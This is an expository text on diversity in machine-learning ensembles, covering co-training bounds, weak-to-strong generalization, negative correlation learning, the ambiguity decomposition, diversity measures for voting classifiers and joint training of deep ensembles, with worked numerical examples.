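Many datasets have no natural division into views. Wang and Zhou argued in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007) that two learners can still train each other on the same features if they are sufficiently different. The learners could use two different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different settings.

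Suppose there are l correctly labelled examples, and the first learner labels u more for the second. The learners' errors start below limits a₀ and b₀ respectively, both under 0.5. Let d be the rate at which the retrained second learner disagrees with the first. Under the theorem's conditions, the second learner's new error is, with high probability, below

b₁ = (l·b₀ + u·a₀ − u·d) / l,

or zero if this is negative. The limit improves on b₀ when d is greater than a₀. The reasoning is that the second learner chooses the rule that best fits all l + u labels. A rule that often contradicts the first learner's labels can win only if it fits the correct ones very well.

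The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. It requires l·b₀ to be at least ln(|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses and δ the permitted chance of failure. It also sets an upper limit on l·b₀ that grows only with the logarithm of u·a₀. For a class of just four rules and δ = 0.05, both requirements can be met only if u·a₀ is above about 1,000. If a₀ and b₀ are both 0.3, the first learner has to supply about 3,400 labels, while 15 correct ones would be enough to start. Wang and Zhou's second theorem shows that when u is much larger than l, the second learner becomes a near copy of the first and improvement stops, so the two theorems together leave little room for the predicted gain.

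The experiments are better evidence. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 20 runs. For the course pages, the experiments used a support vector machine on each view, and each pair of errors lists the page view first, then the link view. For the other datasets, they used a support vector machine and naive Bayes on the same features, and the errors are listed in that order.

| Data and starting labels | Errors before | Errors after | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
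|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages, 12 | 15.1%, 17.9% | 11.9%, 12.7% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Mushrooms, 6 | 17.3%, 16.8% | 13.0%, 13.4% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Chess endgames, 70 | 13.7%, 22.0% | 13.4%, 16.4% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe boards, 40 | 35.5%, 39.2% | 35.9%, 39.6% | 18.1% | 9.3% |

Using different learners on the same features did help with the mushrooms, and on the chess endgames the weaker learner partly caught up. On the tic-tac-toe boards, disagreement fell by half while both errors rose slightly. By the formula for s, the share of boards that both classifiers got wrong rose from about 28 to 33 per cent. This is an estimate, because Wang and Zhou measured disagreement on the training pool and errors on separate test data. The classifiers came to agree more often even though both started out no better than a rule that always gives the more common label, and so had little useful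 information to give each other.

### Lowering disagreement and raising it

The same unlabelled pictures can lead co-training and DivDis in opposite directions. Suppose two models each receive the whole picture and each learns one of the four rules that fit the source data. Their disagreement on the target data depends on the pair:

| Pair of rules | Disagreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and animal | 0 | 0, 0 |
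| Background and background | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both and both, or either and either | 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Animal or background with both or either | ¼ | 0 or ½, and ¼ |
| Animal and background | ½ | 0, ½ |
| Both and either | ½ | ¼, ¼ |

Co-training trains the models towards the same labels, so it favours the pairs with no disagreement. Any of the four rules meets this condition, and simplicity bias would probably lead both models to the background rule. DivDis pushes the models' outputs on target data apart, so it favours the last two pairs, only one of which contains the correct rule.

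Lowering disagreement makes sense if the correct rules for the two learners always match on the target data. Any disagreement is then a mistake, and removing it improves at least one learner. Independence or expansion is also needed to keep the learners from coming to share their mistakes. Raising disagreement makes sense if a correct rule and a spurious rule both fit the source data but give different answers on some of the target data. The disagreement then shows where a human label would be useful.

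When this assumption is false, raising disagreement causes errors, and the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on them. If the target data contained only matched pictures, every rule that fits the source data would be right on all of them. Forcing two models to disagree on 20 per cent of these pictures would make at least one model wrong on 10 per cent or more.

A team can partly check which situation it is in by comparing how often the classifiers disagree on the two datasets. If the views are compatible, two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs can disagree on at most 10 per cent. If they never disagree on the source data but disagree on half of the target data, either the views are not compatible on the target data or at least one classifier is inaccurate there. Either way, letting them label target pictures for each other would be unwise. Low disagreement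 on the target data is less informative, because two classifiers that rely on the same background rule would also agree.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers now often train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker teacher, such as keyword rules or a smaller language model. The student sometimes becomes more accurate than the teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this effect with a form of expansion and shows that one of its theorems generalizes Blum and Mitchell's co-training results.

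In the running example, the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could fit these labels perfectly by copying the two rules, but it would then repeat the teacher's mistakes and learn nothing about other reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences can correct some of the mistakes and classify reviews that the teacher left unlabelled.

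Lang and colleagues assign each input a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. Take the inputs of one class that the teacher labels, and divide them into a set A with correct labels and a set B with wrong ones. The relevant sets U within B expand if

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

whenever U is larger than some minimum share of B. Here N(U) contains all the neighbours of U, and c is a constant.

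Suppose the teacher labels 100 positive reviews and gets 20 wrong, and that any fraction of those 20 has neighbours among at least the same fraction of the other 80. If a student that always gives neighbours the same label copies all 20 mistakes, it must also mislabel the other 80 reviews, so it contradicts 80 of the teacher's labels. If it copies half of the mistakes, it contradicts at least 40 correct labels and the 10 wrong ones it didn't copy. If it labels everything correctly, it contradicts only 20. Training the student to fit the teacher's labels as closely as possible therefore favours the correct rule.

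A co-training classifier meets the neighbour requirement automatically, because it must give the same label to any two inputs that look the same in its view. Real students are less consistent, so Lang and colleagues require only that the student usually gives an input and a random neighbour the same label. If the labels differ 1 per cent of the time on average, then on at least 90 per cent of inputs the student differs from no more than 10 per cent of the neighbours. They also prove that a finite sample is enough to check expansion, and they found evidence of expansion in real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

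In the cow and camel example, whether the student can correct the teacher depends on which pictures it treats as neighbours. Suppose the teacher labels pictures by their background, and 5 per cent of the pictures of each animal show it on the other's usual background. If the student treats pictures of the same animal as neighbours, a cow on sand is close to many cows on grass, which the teacher labels correctly, so the student can learn to label it a cow too. If the student instead treats pictures with the same background as neighbours, the cow on sand is close to camels on sand, and the student can copy the teacher's mistake while still giving neighbouring pictures the same label.

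In the target data, the teacher labels half of the cows "cow" and half "camel". Both labels fit equally well, so training on this data doesn't favor the correct one, even for the first student. Lang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, in every class, the teacher is right on more than half of the inputs it labels.

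## Negative correlation learning

Query by committee and co-training use disagreement to learn about labels. Negative correlation learning trains several networks together so that their errors cancel when their predictions are averaged. The theory concerns regression, where the answer is a number, such as a house price, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value.

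### The ambiguity identity

The method rests on a short piece of algebra that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for any ensemble that averages its outputs. Suppose M networks return the predictions f₁, f₂ and so on for one input. Let f̄ be their mean and t the correct answer. Each network's error has two parts:

fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t).

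Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − t)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − t).

Averaged over the networks, the last term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − t)² = (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − t)² − (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's error therefore equals the members' average error minus their ambiguity. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and add up to one.

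For example, suppose the correct answer is 10 and three networks predict 7, 10 and 16. Their squared errors are 9, 0 and 36, which average 15. The mean prediction is 11, and the squared distances of the three predictions from it are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The ensemble's squared error is 15 − 14 = 1. This is far below the average error, but the second network did better because it was exactly right.

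Ambiguity does not depend on the correct answer, so an error that all the members share does not change it. If the same three networks had predicted 12, 15 and 21, their ambiguity would still be 14, but the ensemble's error would be 36.

Ambiguity can be computed without correct answers, so it can also guide the choice of inputs to label. The average error can't be smaller than the ambiguity, so an input with high ambiguity must have a high average error, though low ambiguity doesn't imply a low error. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to extend query by committee to regression. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave, starting from one example and repeatedly requesting the answer for the most ambiguous of 800 random inputs. Over 80 runs, the networks generalized significantly better than with random examples, and the results varied less.

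Their attempt to raise ambiguity during training was less successful. They gave each of the five networks a different 160 of the 200 training examples, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of data. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network received all 200. In other set-ups, training on different subsets sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

### Bias, variance and covariance

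The ambiguity identity describes one set of trained networks. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, analysed what happens on average if someone repeats the whole training process many times, with new random data or new starting weights. Leaving out noise in the answers, the expected squared error of the ensemble is

bias² + (1/M) · var + (1 − 1/M) · covar.

Bias is the difference between a member's expected prediction and the correct answer, averaged over the members. Since the differences keep their signs, a member that is usually too high can offset one that is usually too low. The variance term, var, measures how much a member's prediction varies around its expected value between repetitions. The covariance term, covar, measures whether two members' predictions tend to move in the same direction.

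Suppose ten members have no bias and a variance of 1 each. If they vary independently, the covariance is zero and the ensemble's expected error is 0.1. With a covariance of 0.5, the error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5. A covariance of −1/9 would reduce the error to zero. This is why Liu and Yao's *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), which presents the method, aims for negatively correlated errors, not merely uncorrelated ones.

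Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the networks share. If every network learns the background rule, the variance and covariance for a cow on sand are both zero, and the squared error stays at 1 however many networks the ensemble contains.

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, connected the two decompositions and found that the average error and the ambiguity share a term, which is the members' average variance plus the spread of their expected predictions. Spreading the members out therefore raises their average error as well as their ambiguity, so one can't simply maximize the ambiguity.

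### The correlation penalty

Brown and colleagues trace the first training method of this kind to a 1996 paper by Rosen, who trained networks one after another and penalized each for making errors correlated with those of the earlier networks. Liu and Yao trained all the networks at the same time. In their best-known version, the loss of network i on one example is

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λpᵢ, with pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) Σ(fⱼ − f̄),

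where the sum runs over all the other networks. The penalty pᵢ is positive if network i lies on the same side of the mean as the others combined. But this can't happen. The deviations of all the networks add up to zero, so those of the others add up to −(fᵢ − f̄), and

pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)².

The correlation penalty is thus a reward for distance from the ensemble's mean, and λ sets its size.

To train the networks, Liu and Yao used the gradient

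(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄).

They derived it by treating f̄ as a constant and then using the fact that the deviations sum to zero, which is inconsistent, since f̄ changes whenever fᵢ does. Brown and colleagues showed that the two steps together nevertheless give a useful result. Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of the average error minus λ times the ambiguity. Substituting the ambiguity identity turns that loss into

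(1 − λ) × average error of the members + λ × error of the ensemble.

With λ = 0, each network trains separately to reduce its own error. With λ = 1, the networks train as parts of one large model to reduce only the ensemble's error. Values in between combine the two aims.

The gradient also splits into (f̄ − t) + (1 − λ)(fᵢ − f̄). The first part moves all the predictions together until their mean is correct. The second pulls each prediction towards the mean, less strongly as λ rises. The table shows this for predictions of 7, 10 and 16 when the correct answer is 10. It assumes that each prediction can move freely and takes one full step against the gradient, whereas Brown and colleagues used steps a tenth as large.

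| λ | Predictions after one step | Mean | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8, 9.5, 12.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6, 9, 15 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 4, 8.5, 17.5 | 10 | 31.5 |

The mean reaches the correct answer in every row. With λ = 1, the second network starts exactly right but moves to 9 to correct the mean, and afterwards no network is right. This doesn't matter if the team will only use the average.

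A real network can't adjust each prediction independently, because the same weights determine its outputs for every input. If a small network can't fit all the examples, a higher λ lets it be wrong on some of them, as long as the other networks compensate for its errors. *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* describes this as specialization and cooperation among the networks.

### An upper limit on λ

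Liu and Yao noticed that a positive λ could reduce covariance, but too large a value made variance rise quickly and increased the total error. They proposed keeping λ between 0 and 1 so that neither weight in the mixture would be negative. Brown and colleagues questioned this justification and looked for a limit on λ in the shape of the loss.

They considered networks whose final output is a weighted sum of the outputs of their hidden units. If φ is the output of one hidden unit, the second derivative of the network's loss with respect to that unit's weight is

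[1 − λ(1 − 1/M)] φ².

Unless this is positive, the loss has no minimum for training to settle in. The condition is

λ < M/(M − 1),

which allows values up to 2 for two networks, 1.11 for ten and 1.02 for fifty. The limit depends only on the number of networks, and not on their size or on the data.

This condition is necessary but does not guarantee stable training. It considers one weight at a time with the other networks held fixed, but two networks can also push each other apart. If they predict t + d and t − d, their mean is already correct, and the gradient for the first is (1 − λ)d. For any λ above 1, each network therefore moves further from t at every step. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) cites a later proof that minimizing the loss makes the weights diverge for every λ above 1, so Liu and Yao's range was correct.

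In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the test error usually fell as they increased λ, then rose abruptly when the weights became extremely large. The rise occurred at almost the same value of λ on three datasets. This value was close to 1 for large ensembles, although a few small ones remained stable a little beyond it.

### Results against other ensembles

In *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999), Liu and Yao tested their method on the Mackey-Glass series, a standard forecasting problem generated by a chaotic equation, and on decisions about Australian credit card applications. They reported that the ensembles generalized well on both.

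Brown and colleagues provide more detailed comparisons. One task was to predict how a chemical compound divides between two solvents, which affects how the body absorbs it. They used 5,530 compounds for training, 691 to choose the penalty strength and 691 for testing. The ensemble had 12 networks with six hidden units each, and the chosen strength corresponds to a λ of about 0.92.

| Method | Mean squared error on test compounds |
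|---|---|
| Negative correlation learning | 0.587 (± 0.017) |
| Gaussian process | 0.601 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 0.658 |
| Same 12 networks, trained separately | 0.769 (± 0.015) |
| Always predicting the training average | 2.69 |

Networks trained with the penalty had an error 24 per cent lower than networks trained separately. The advantage over the Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions, is much less certain, because its result of 0.601 lies inside the 95 per cent confidence interval for negative correlation learning. The figures for the Gaussian process and the mixture of experts came from an earlier study that divided the data in the same way.

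They also compared the method with bagging and with boosting, which trains models in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. Negative correlation learning did significantly better than both on an artificial dataset with added noise and ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, and its lead grew with the number of networks. On Boston house prices, bagging and boosting both did significantly better than negative correlation learning. Brown and colleagues suggest that the adjustable penalty is particularly useful for noisy data, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

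The benefit was greatest for large ensembles of small networks. On the chemical data, 16 networks with two hidden units each, trained with the penalty, matched 16 networks with six hidden units each. On the house prices, the penalty barely changed the error of five networks with 50 hidden units each, from 0.0319 to 0.0313, each with a margin of 0.001. Each of these networks was probably flexible enough to fit the training data on its own, which left few errors for the others to cancel. Brown and colleagues recommend starting with at least ten networks of two to five hidden units.

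The best λ varies by problem. In *Lambda as a Complexity Control in Negative Correlation Learning*, Eastwood and Gabrys tried eight values, ranging from separate to fully joint training, on four classification datasets. They also varied the number and size of the networks. The most accurate setting used fully joint training on the two medical datasets (liver disorders and cancer), about two sevenths of the full penalty on one artificial dataset, and no penalty on the other. They chose these settings using the test data, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic, but the settings vary enough to rule out a single best value.

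### Diversity as the reverse of regularization

Reeve and Brown explain why full cooperation can reduce accuracy. They show that increasing λ has the opposite effect to regularization, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for instance by penalizing large weights.

Effective degrees of freedom measure a model's flexibility. They are the sum, over all training examples, of how much the prediction for an example changes relative to a small change in its training answer. The sum is zero for a model that always returns the same number regardless of its training data, and equals the number of examples for a model that reproduces every training answer.

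Their proof covers networks in which only the final layer learns, so each network's prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. As λ increases from 0 to 1, training error falls and the degrees of freedom rise at an increasing rate. For 100 networks with ten hidden units each, their formula gives 10 degrees of freedom at λ = 0, the same as for one network, because averaging separately trained networks adds no flexibility. At λ = 1, it gives up to 1,000, one for each weight in the combined model.

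A result by the statistician Charles Stein converts this into expected error. If the noise in the training answers is normally distributed with variance σ², and there are N examples and df degrees of freedom, the expected error on the true values at the training inputs is the expected value of

training error + σ²(2·df/N − 1).

With σ² = 1 and N = 5,000, increasing the degrees of freedom from 10 to 1,000 adds about 0.4 to this error. Joint training is then better than separate training only if it reduces the training error by more than 0.4.

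Reeve and Brown also prove that, whenever the answers contain noise, some λ below 1 gives a lower expected error than λ = 1. Only λ = 1 directly minimizes the ensemble's training error, but lowering λ slightly from 1 removes more error from fitting noise than it adds through a worse fit. The best value may be extremely close to 1. In their experiments, the test error typically fell as λ increased, then rose sharply as λ approached 1, but this rise did not occur on one dataset, about the movement of a robot arm.

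A team can also train the ensemble members cooperatively and add ordinary regularization. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* (2009) reports that this combination works better than the original penalty, especially with noisy data. The link between λ and flexibility also seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers, since Reeve and Brown's experiments showed that the degrees of freedom also rise with λ in ensembles of deep networks.

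### An evolutionary version without the penalty

An ensemble trained with the penalty may perform well for other reasons. The system that Liu, Yao and Higuchi built in 2000, for example, combines the penalty with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of 25 networks. In each of 200 generations, it copies two of them with random changes, trains the copies briefly and keeps the fittest 25 of the 27 networks. At the end, the whole population forms the ensemble.

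The system's second source of variety is fitness sharing. Networks that classify the same training example correctly divide the reward for it, so a network gains more by correctly classifying examples that most others misclassify.

*Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles* (Duell, Fermin and Yao, 2006) compares this system at λ = 0.75 and λ = 0, with everything else unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged ensemble over 30 runs.

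| Data | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit cards | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| Breast cancer | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Diabetes | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 79.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the same was true when the networks voted or when the most confident one decided. The penalty also did not reliably make the networks more diverse. It lowered the correlation between their outputs on the credit card and breast cancer data but raised it on the other two datasets. Duell and colleagues suggest that the penalty and fitness sharing may work against each other, because fitness sharing rewards a network according to which examples it gets right, and a network with less correlated outputs may not survive that selection.

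Duell and colleagues conclude that fitness sharing is essential and the penalty is not. The comparison supports only the claim about the penalty, since both versions used fitness sharing. The result is also narrow, because the networks trained for only five passes through the data at a time and the penalty was an earlier version that measures each network's deviation from the correct answer instead of from the ensemble's mean. Duell and colleagues accept that training with the penalty works better than training the networks separately when no evolutionary algorithm is involved.

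### Two networks, cows and camels

Suppose a team uses the negative correlation penalty to train two networks on the source pictures, with "cow" coded as 1 and "camel" as 0. Once both networks fit the data, each returns 1 for a cow on grass and 0 for a camel on sand. Both outputs equal their mean, so the ambiguity and the penalty's gradient are zero. The loss is the same whether both networks classify by background or one classifies by background and the other by animal. The loss has no term for a cow on sand because the training data contain no such picture.

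Krogh and Vedelsby had already found that networks trained to a low error on the same examples have low ambiguity on those examples. Increasing λ does not solve this problem. For any λ below 1, both terms of the mixed loss are zero only when every network fits every source picture. At λ = 1, the networks may return 1.5 and 0.5 for a cow on grass, but they then disagree about a picture that is already labelled. When λ is above 1, the networks diverge.

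The penalty affects the networks before they fit the data, but it need not steer them towards different features, as the linear model used earlier to explain simplicity bias shows. In that model, every source picture changes a network's two weights in the ratio A to B, where A and B are the strengths of the animal and background signals. The penalty can change the size or sign of a step, but not this ratio. If both networks start with weights close to zero and the background signal is clearly stronger, both will follow the background rule for any λ below 1.

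*Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning* (Chen, Jiang and Yao, 2018) later applied the penalty to unlabelled data as well, where fitting the labels does not force the ambiguity to zero.

### Averaging a pair or choosing from it

Even on the target data, an ensemble's ambiguity is a poor indicator of whether it contains the correct rule. The next table gives the squared errors of four pairs of rules on target data in which half the pictures are mismatched.

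| Pair of rules | Average error | Ambiguity | Error of the mean | Error of the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal and background | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Both and either | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Background and background | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second and third pairs have identical means on every picture, so a team that plans to average outputs has no reason to prefer one over the other. A team that plans to select one model has reason to prefer the second pair, which contains a perfect rule, unlike the third.

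Negative correlation learning is designed for averaging, where every member may be wrong as long as the errors cancel. Sollich and Krogh found in *Learning with ensembles* that large ensembles can even benefit from members that overfit their training data. A single member used alone would still overfit, but the other members would no longer correct its errors.

Selection, unlike averaging, requires one network to be accurate, even if the mean is wrong. Suppose nine networks follow the background rule and output 0 for a cow on sand, while a tenth follows the animal rule and correctly outputs 1. Their mean output is 0.1, with a squared error of 0.81, but a person who selects the tenth network gets no error.

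A weighted average could in principle do the same by giving all the weight to the correct member. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed choosing weights that minimize the members' average error minus their ambiguity, estimating the errors from held-back labelled examples and the ambiguity from unlabelled ones. The animal and background rules both have zero error on held-back source pictures, and their ambiguity on target pictures is largest with equal weights. The method would therefore weight both rules equally and estimate the ensemble's error at 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. Because a squared error can't be negative, the team could tell from this estimate that the source errors don't apply to the target data, but not which rule deserves the weight.

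## Tests of diversity penalties in classifiers and deep networks

The ambiguity identity is exact when an ensemble averages numbers, but most classifiers return labels, and many ensembles combine them by voting. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) points out that labels have no order, so the covariance of two classifiers' outputs is undefined.

With only two labels, one can still code them as 1 and 0 and take the mean. A vote then rounds that mean to 1 or 0, and the rounding breaks the identity. Suppose three classifiers label a picture of a cow:

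| Labels | Ambiguity | Members' average error | Squared error of the mean | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, cow, camel | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| cow, camel, camel | 2/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1 |

Averaging reduces the error by the ambiguity, 2/9, in both rows. Voting reduces it by 1/3 in the first row and increases it by 1/3 in the second, although the classifiers disagree equally in both. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove that if an answer counts only as right or wrong, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the correct label, however the labels are combined.

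### Averaging probabilities

Many classifiers also return a probability for each label, and these can be averaged like any other numbers. Brown and colleagues describe a result by Tumer and Ghosh for this case. If each of M classifiers has the same error E above the unavoidable minimum, and δ is the correlation between their errors, the ensemble's error above the minimum is

E · (1 + δ(M − 1))/M.

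Correlation therefore limits the benefit of averaging probabilities just as covariance does in regression. The derivation assumes that a classifier's errors on different labels are independent, which can't be exactly true because its probabilities must add up to one.

Wood and colleagues give a more general result. For squared error, cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers) and several other losses, they prove that

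expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Here diversity is the average loss between the ensemble's prediction and those of its members, so it doesn't depend on the correct answer. The equation holds only if the ensemble's prediction is the one with the smallest average loss to the members. That prediction is the ordinary mean for squared error and the normalized geometric mean for cross-entropy. The normalized geometric mean is the Mth root of the product of the M members' probabilities for each label, rescaled so that the results add up to one.

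Suppose two networks give "cow" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. The table shows how much lower the ensemble's cross-entropy is than the members' average.

| Way of combining | Combined probability of "cow" | Reduction if the picture shows a cow | Reduction if it shows a camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.835 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

Most ensembles of neural networks combine their members' predictions with the ordinary mean. Such an ensemble still does at least as well as its members do on average, but how much their disagreement helps depends on the label.

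As with ambiguity, more diversity is not always better. When Wood and colleagues trained ensembles to recognize handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks formed the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were much lower.

### Ten measures of diversity

Before this theory existed, researchers had proposed many measures of diversity for voting classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten of them with the accuracy of the vote. All ten use only whether each classifier is right or wrong on each example. The disagreement measure is the share of examples on which exactly one of two classifiers is right. The double-fault measure is the share on which both are wrong. The Q statistic is

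Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc),

where a is the number of examples that both classifiers get right, d the number that both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. It is zero on average for independent classifiers and negative for classifiers that tend to make mistakes on different examples.

In the first experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker generated artificial votes for three, five or nine classifiers. The classifiers had about the same accuracy, and every pair had about the same Q. The rank correlation between each diversity measure and the vote's advantage over the best single classifier was between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value.

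They then dropped the requirement that all pairs be equally dependent and listed all 563 ways three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 examples. Most of the correlations fell to about 0.52. The example below shows why. Both rows have a disagreement of 0.51, and each classifier is right on 60 per cent of the examples.

| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Accuracy of the vote |
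|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 57% |
| 3 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 83% |

The first row is Kuncheva and Whitaker's own example. In it, thirteen correct answers are wasted because the other two classifiers outvote the correct one. The vote is less accurate than any single classifier, even though the classifiers' errors are negatively correlated.

The results on real data were weaker still. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten features of breast tumours among three classifiers in every possible 4-4-2 and 4-3-3 split, which gave 14,700 ensembles. The strongest correlation between any diversity measure and the majority vote's advantage over the best single classifier was 0.38, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value on this data. In further tests with nine classifiers on two other datasets, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30.

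The double-fault measure did reach a correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote in one of these tests, but it counts shared errors, so it partly measures accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva also found that only this measure and one other correlated reasonably well with majority voting, which they expected for the same reason.

Kuncheva and Whitaker note that the vote improved little on the best classifier in the tumour experiment, so there was little improvement for a diversity measure to predict. They suggest that boosting, which builds more varied ensembles, might show a stronger link between diversity and improvement. But small improvements are common in practice, so a team can't rely on a diversity score to identify the better ensemble.

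Like ambiguity, the double fault and the Q statistic can't identify which pair of rules contains the correct one. On the target data, the double fault is zero for the "animal" and "background" pair and also for the "both" and "either" pair. The Q statistic is −1, its most diverse value, for "both" and "either", but it is undefined for "animal" and "background" because the "animal" rule makes no mistakes.

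### Training an ensemble on its joint loss

A deep ensemble usually averages the predictions of several copies of one neural network, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks can also be trained together to reduce the loss of the averaged prediction, which is the only output the ensemble uses. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared the two approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Separate training was more accurate for all eight network designs tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. The table shows five of these designs.

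| Network | Members | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.0% | 53.4% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

To study the difference, Jeffares and colleagues define diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, and train on

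average loss − β · diversity.

This combined loss extends negative correlation learning to losses other than squared error. β replaces λ, with 0 again meaning separate training and 1 meaning joint training. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the upper limit of 1 on β applies to any unbounded loss.

### Learner collusion

They attribute the poor results to learner collusion, in which networks shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. Suppose the correct answer is y and two networks predict y + 0.5 and y − 0.5. Their mean is exactly y, so the joint loss is zero. Their ambiguity is 0.25, although they have learned nothing more than two networks that both predict y. If the shifts were 50 instead of 0.5, the ambiguity would be 2,500 and the joint loss would still be zero.

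A shift of c adds c² to both the average error and the ambiguity. These cancel in the joint loss, so it is the same for the shifted predictions as for two correct ones. A shift raises the combined loss by (1 − β)c². For a shift of 0.5, that is 0.25 under separate training, 0.025 at β = 0.9 and zero at β = 1. The problem should therefore appear mainly when β is close to 1.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for this effect in ensembles of small networks on four regression datasets. They increased β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran three tests:

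- They measured diversity on test data. It stayed fairly low for most values of β but rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- They calculated how far each network's predictions lay from the ensemble's on average, and subtracted this constant from the network's predictions. In the two-network example, this would remove all the ambiguity. In the experiments, it typically removed about half the diversity at β = 1.
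- They removed 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the networks at random. The error rose steeply near β = 1 but changed little at lower values. In the two-network example, removing either network raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25.

These tests provide good evidence that the shifts occur, but less evidence that they cause the loss of accuracy. Subtracting the constants leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, so constant shifts can't have made those predictions worse. Shifts that vary between inputs could have, because they might cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. Jeffares and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss was larger with joint training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. However, Reeve and Brown's work on degrees of freedom predicts a similar gap simply because joint training turns the ensemble into one large,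 flexible model.

At β = 1, the individual networks performed poorly, as did their average, so selecting a single network would not have solved the problem. Intermediate values of β did much less harm, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partial joint training may be worth pursuing.

### Encouraging and discouraging diversity

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested diversity penalties on a larger scale. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using four ways of rewarding or penalizing differences between the networks' predictions. One of the four used the same definition of diversity as Jeffares and colleagues. The results depended on the size of the networks:

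| Networks | Change | Ensembles | Result compared with separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Encourage diversity | 86 | 73% improved |
| Large | Encourage diversity | 134 | 61% got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Small | Discourage diversity | 82 | 56% got worse, 40% stayed the same, 4% improved |
| Large | Discourage diversity | 149 | 74% stayed the same or improved |

Discouraging diversity was mostly harmless for large networks but only sometimes helpful. On ImageNet, three separately trained ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent under a mild penalty on diversity. Rewarding diversity lowered accuracy to 71.1 per cent at a strength equivalent to β = 0.5 and to 70.2 per cent at β = 0.9. Jeffares and colleagues found a much larger loss of 5.4 points with five ResNet-18 networks at β = 1. The two experiments used different training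 set-ups, but together they suggest that most of the harm from rewarding diversity comes near full joint training (β = 1).

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large networks to confident, correct predictions. If two networks both give the correct label a probability of 0.98, they can't differ much unless one becomes less confident. If one falls to 0.5, the mean falls to 0.74, and the other network can't raise it back to 0.98 because a probability can't exceed 1. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions, while small networks make more uncertain or wrong ones, which leave more room for improvement.

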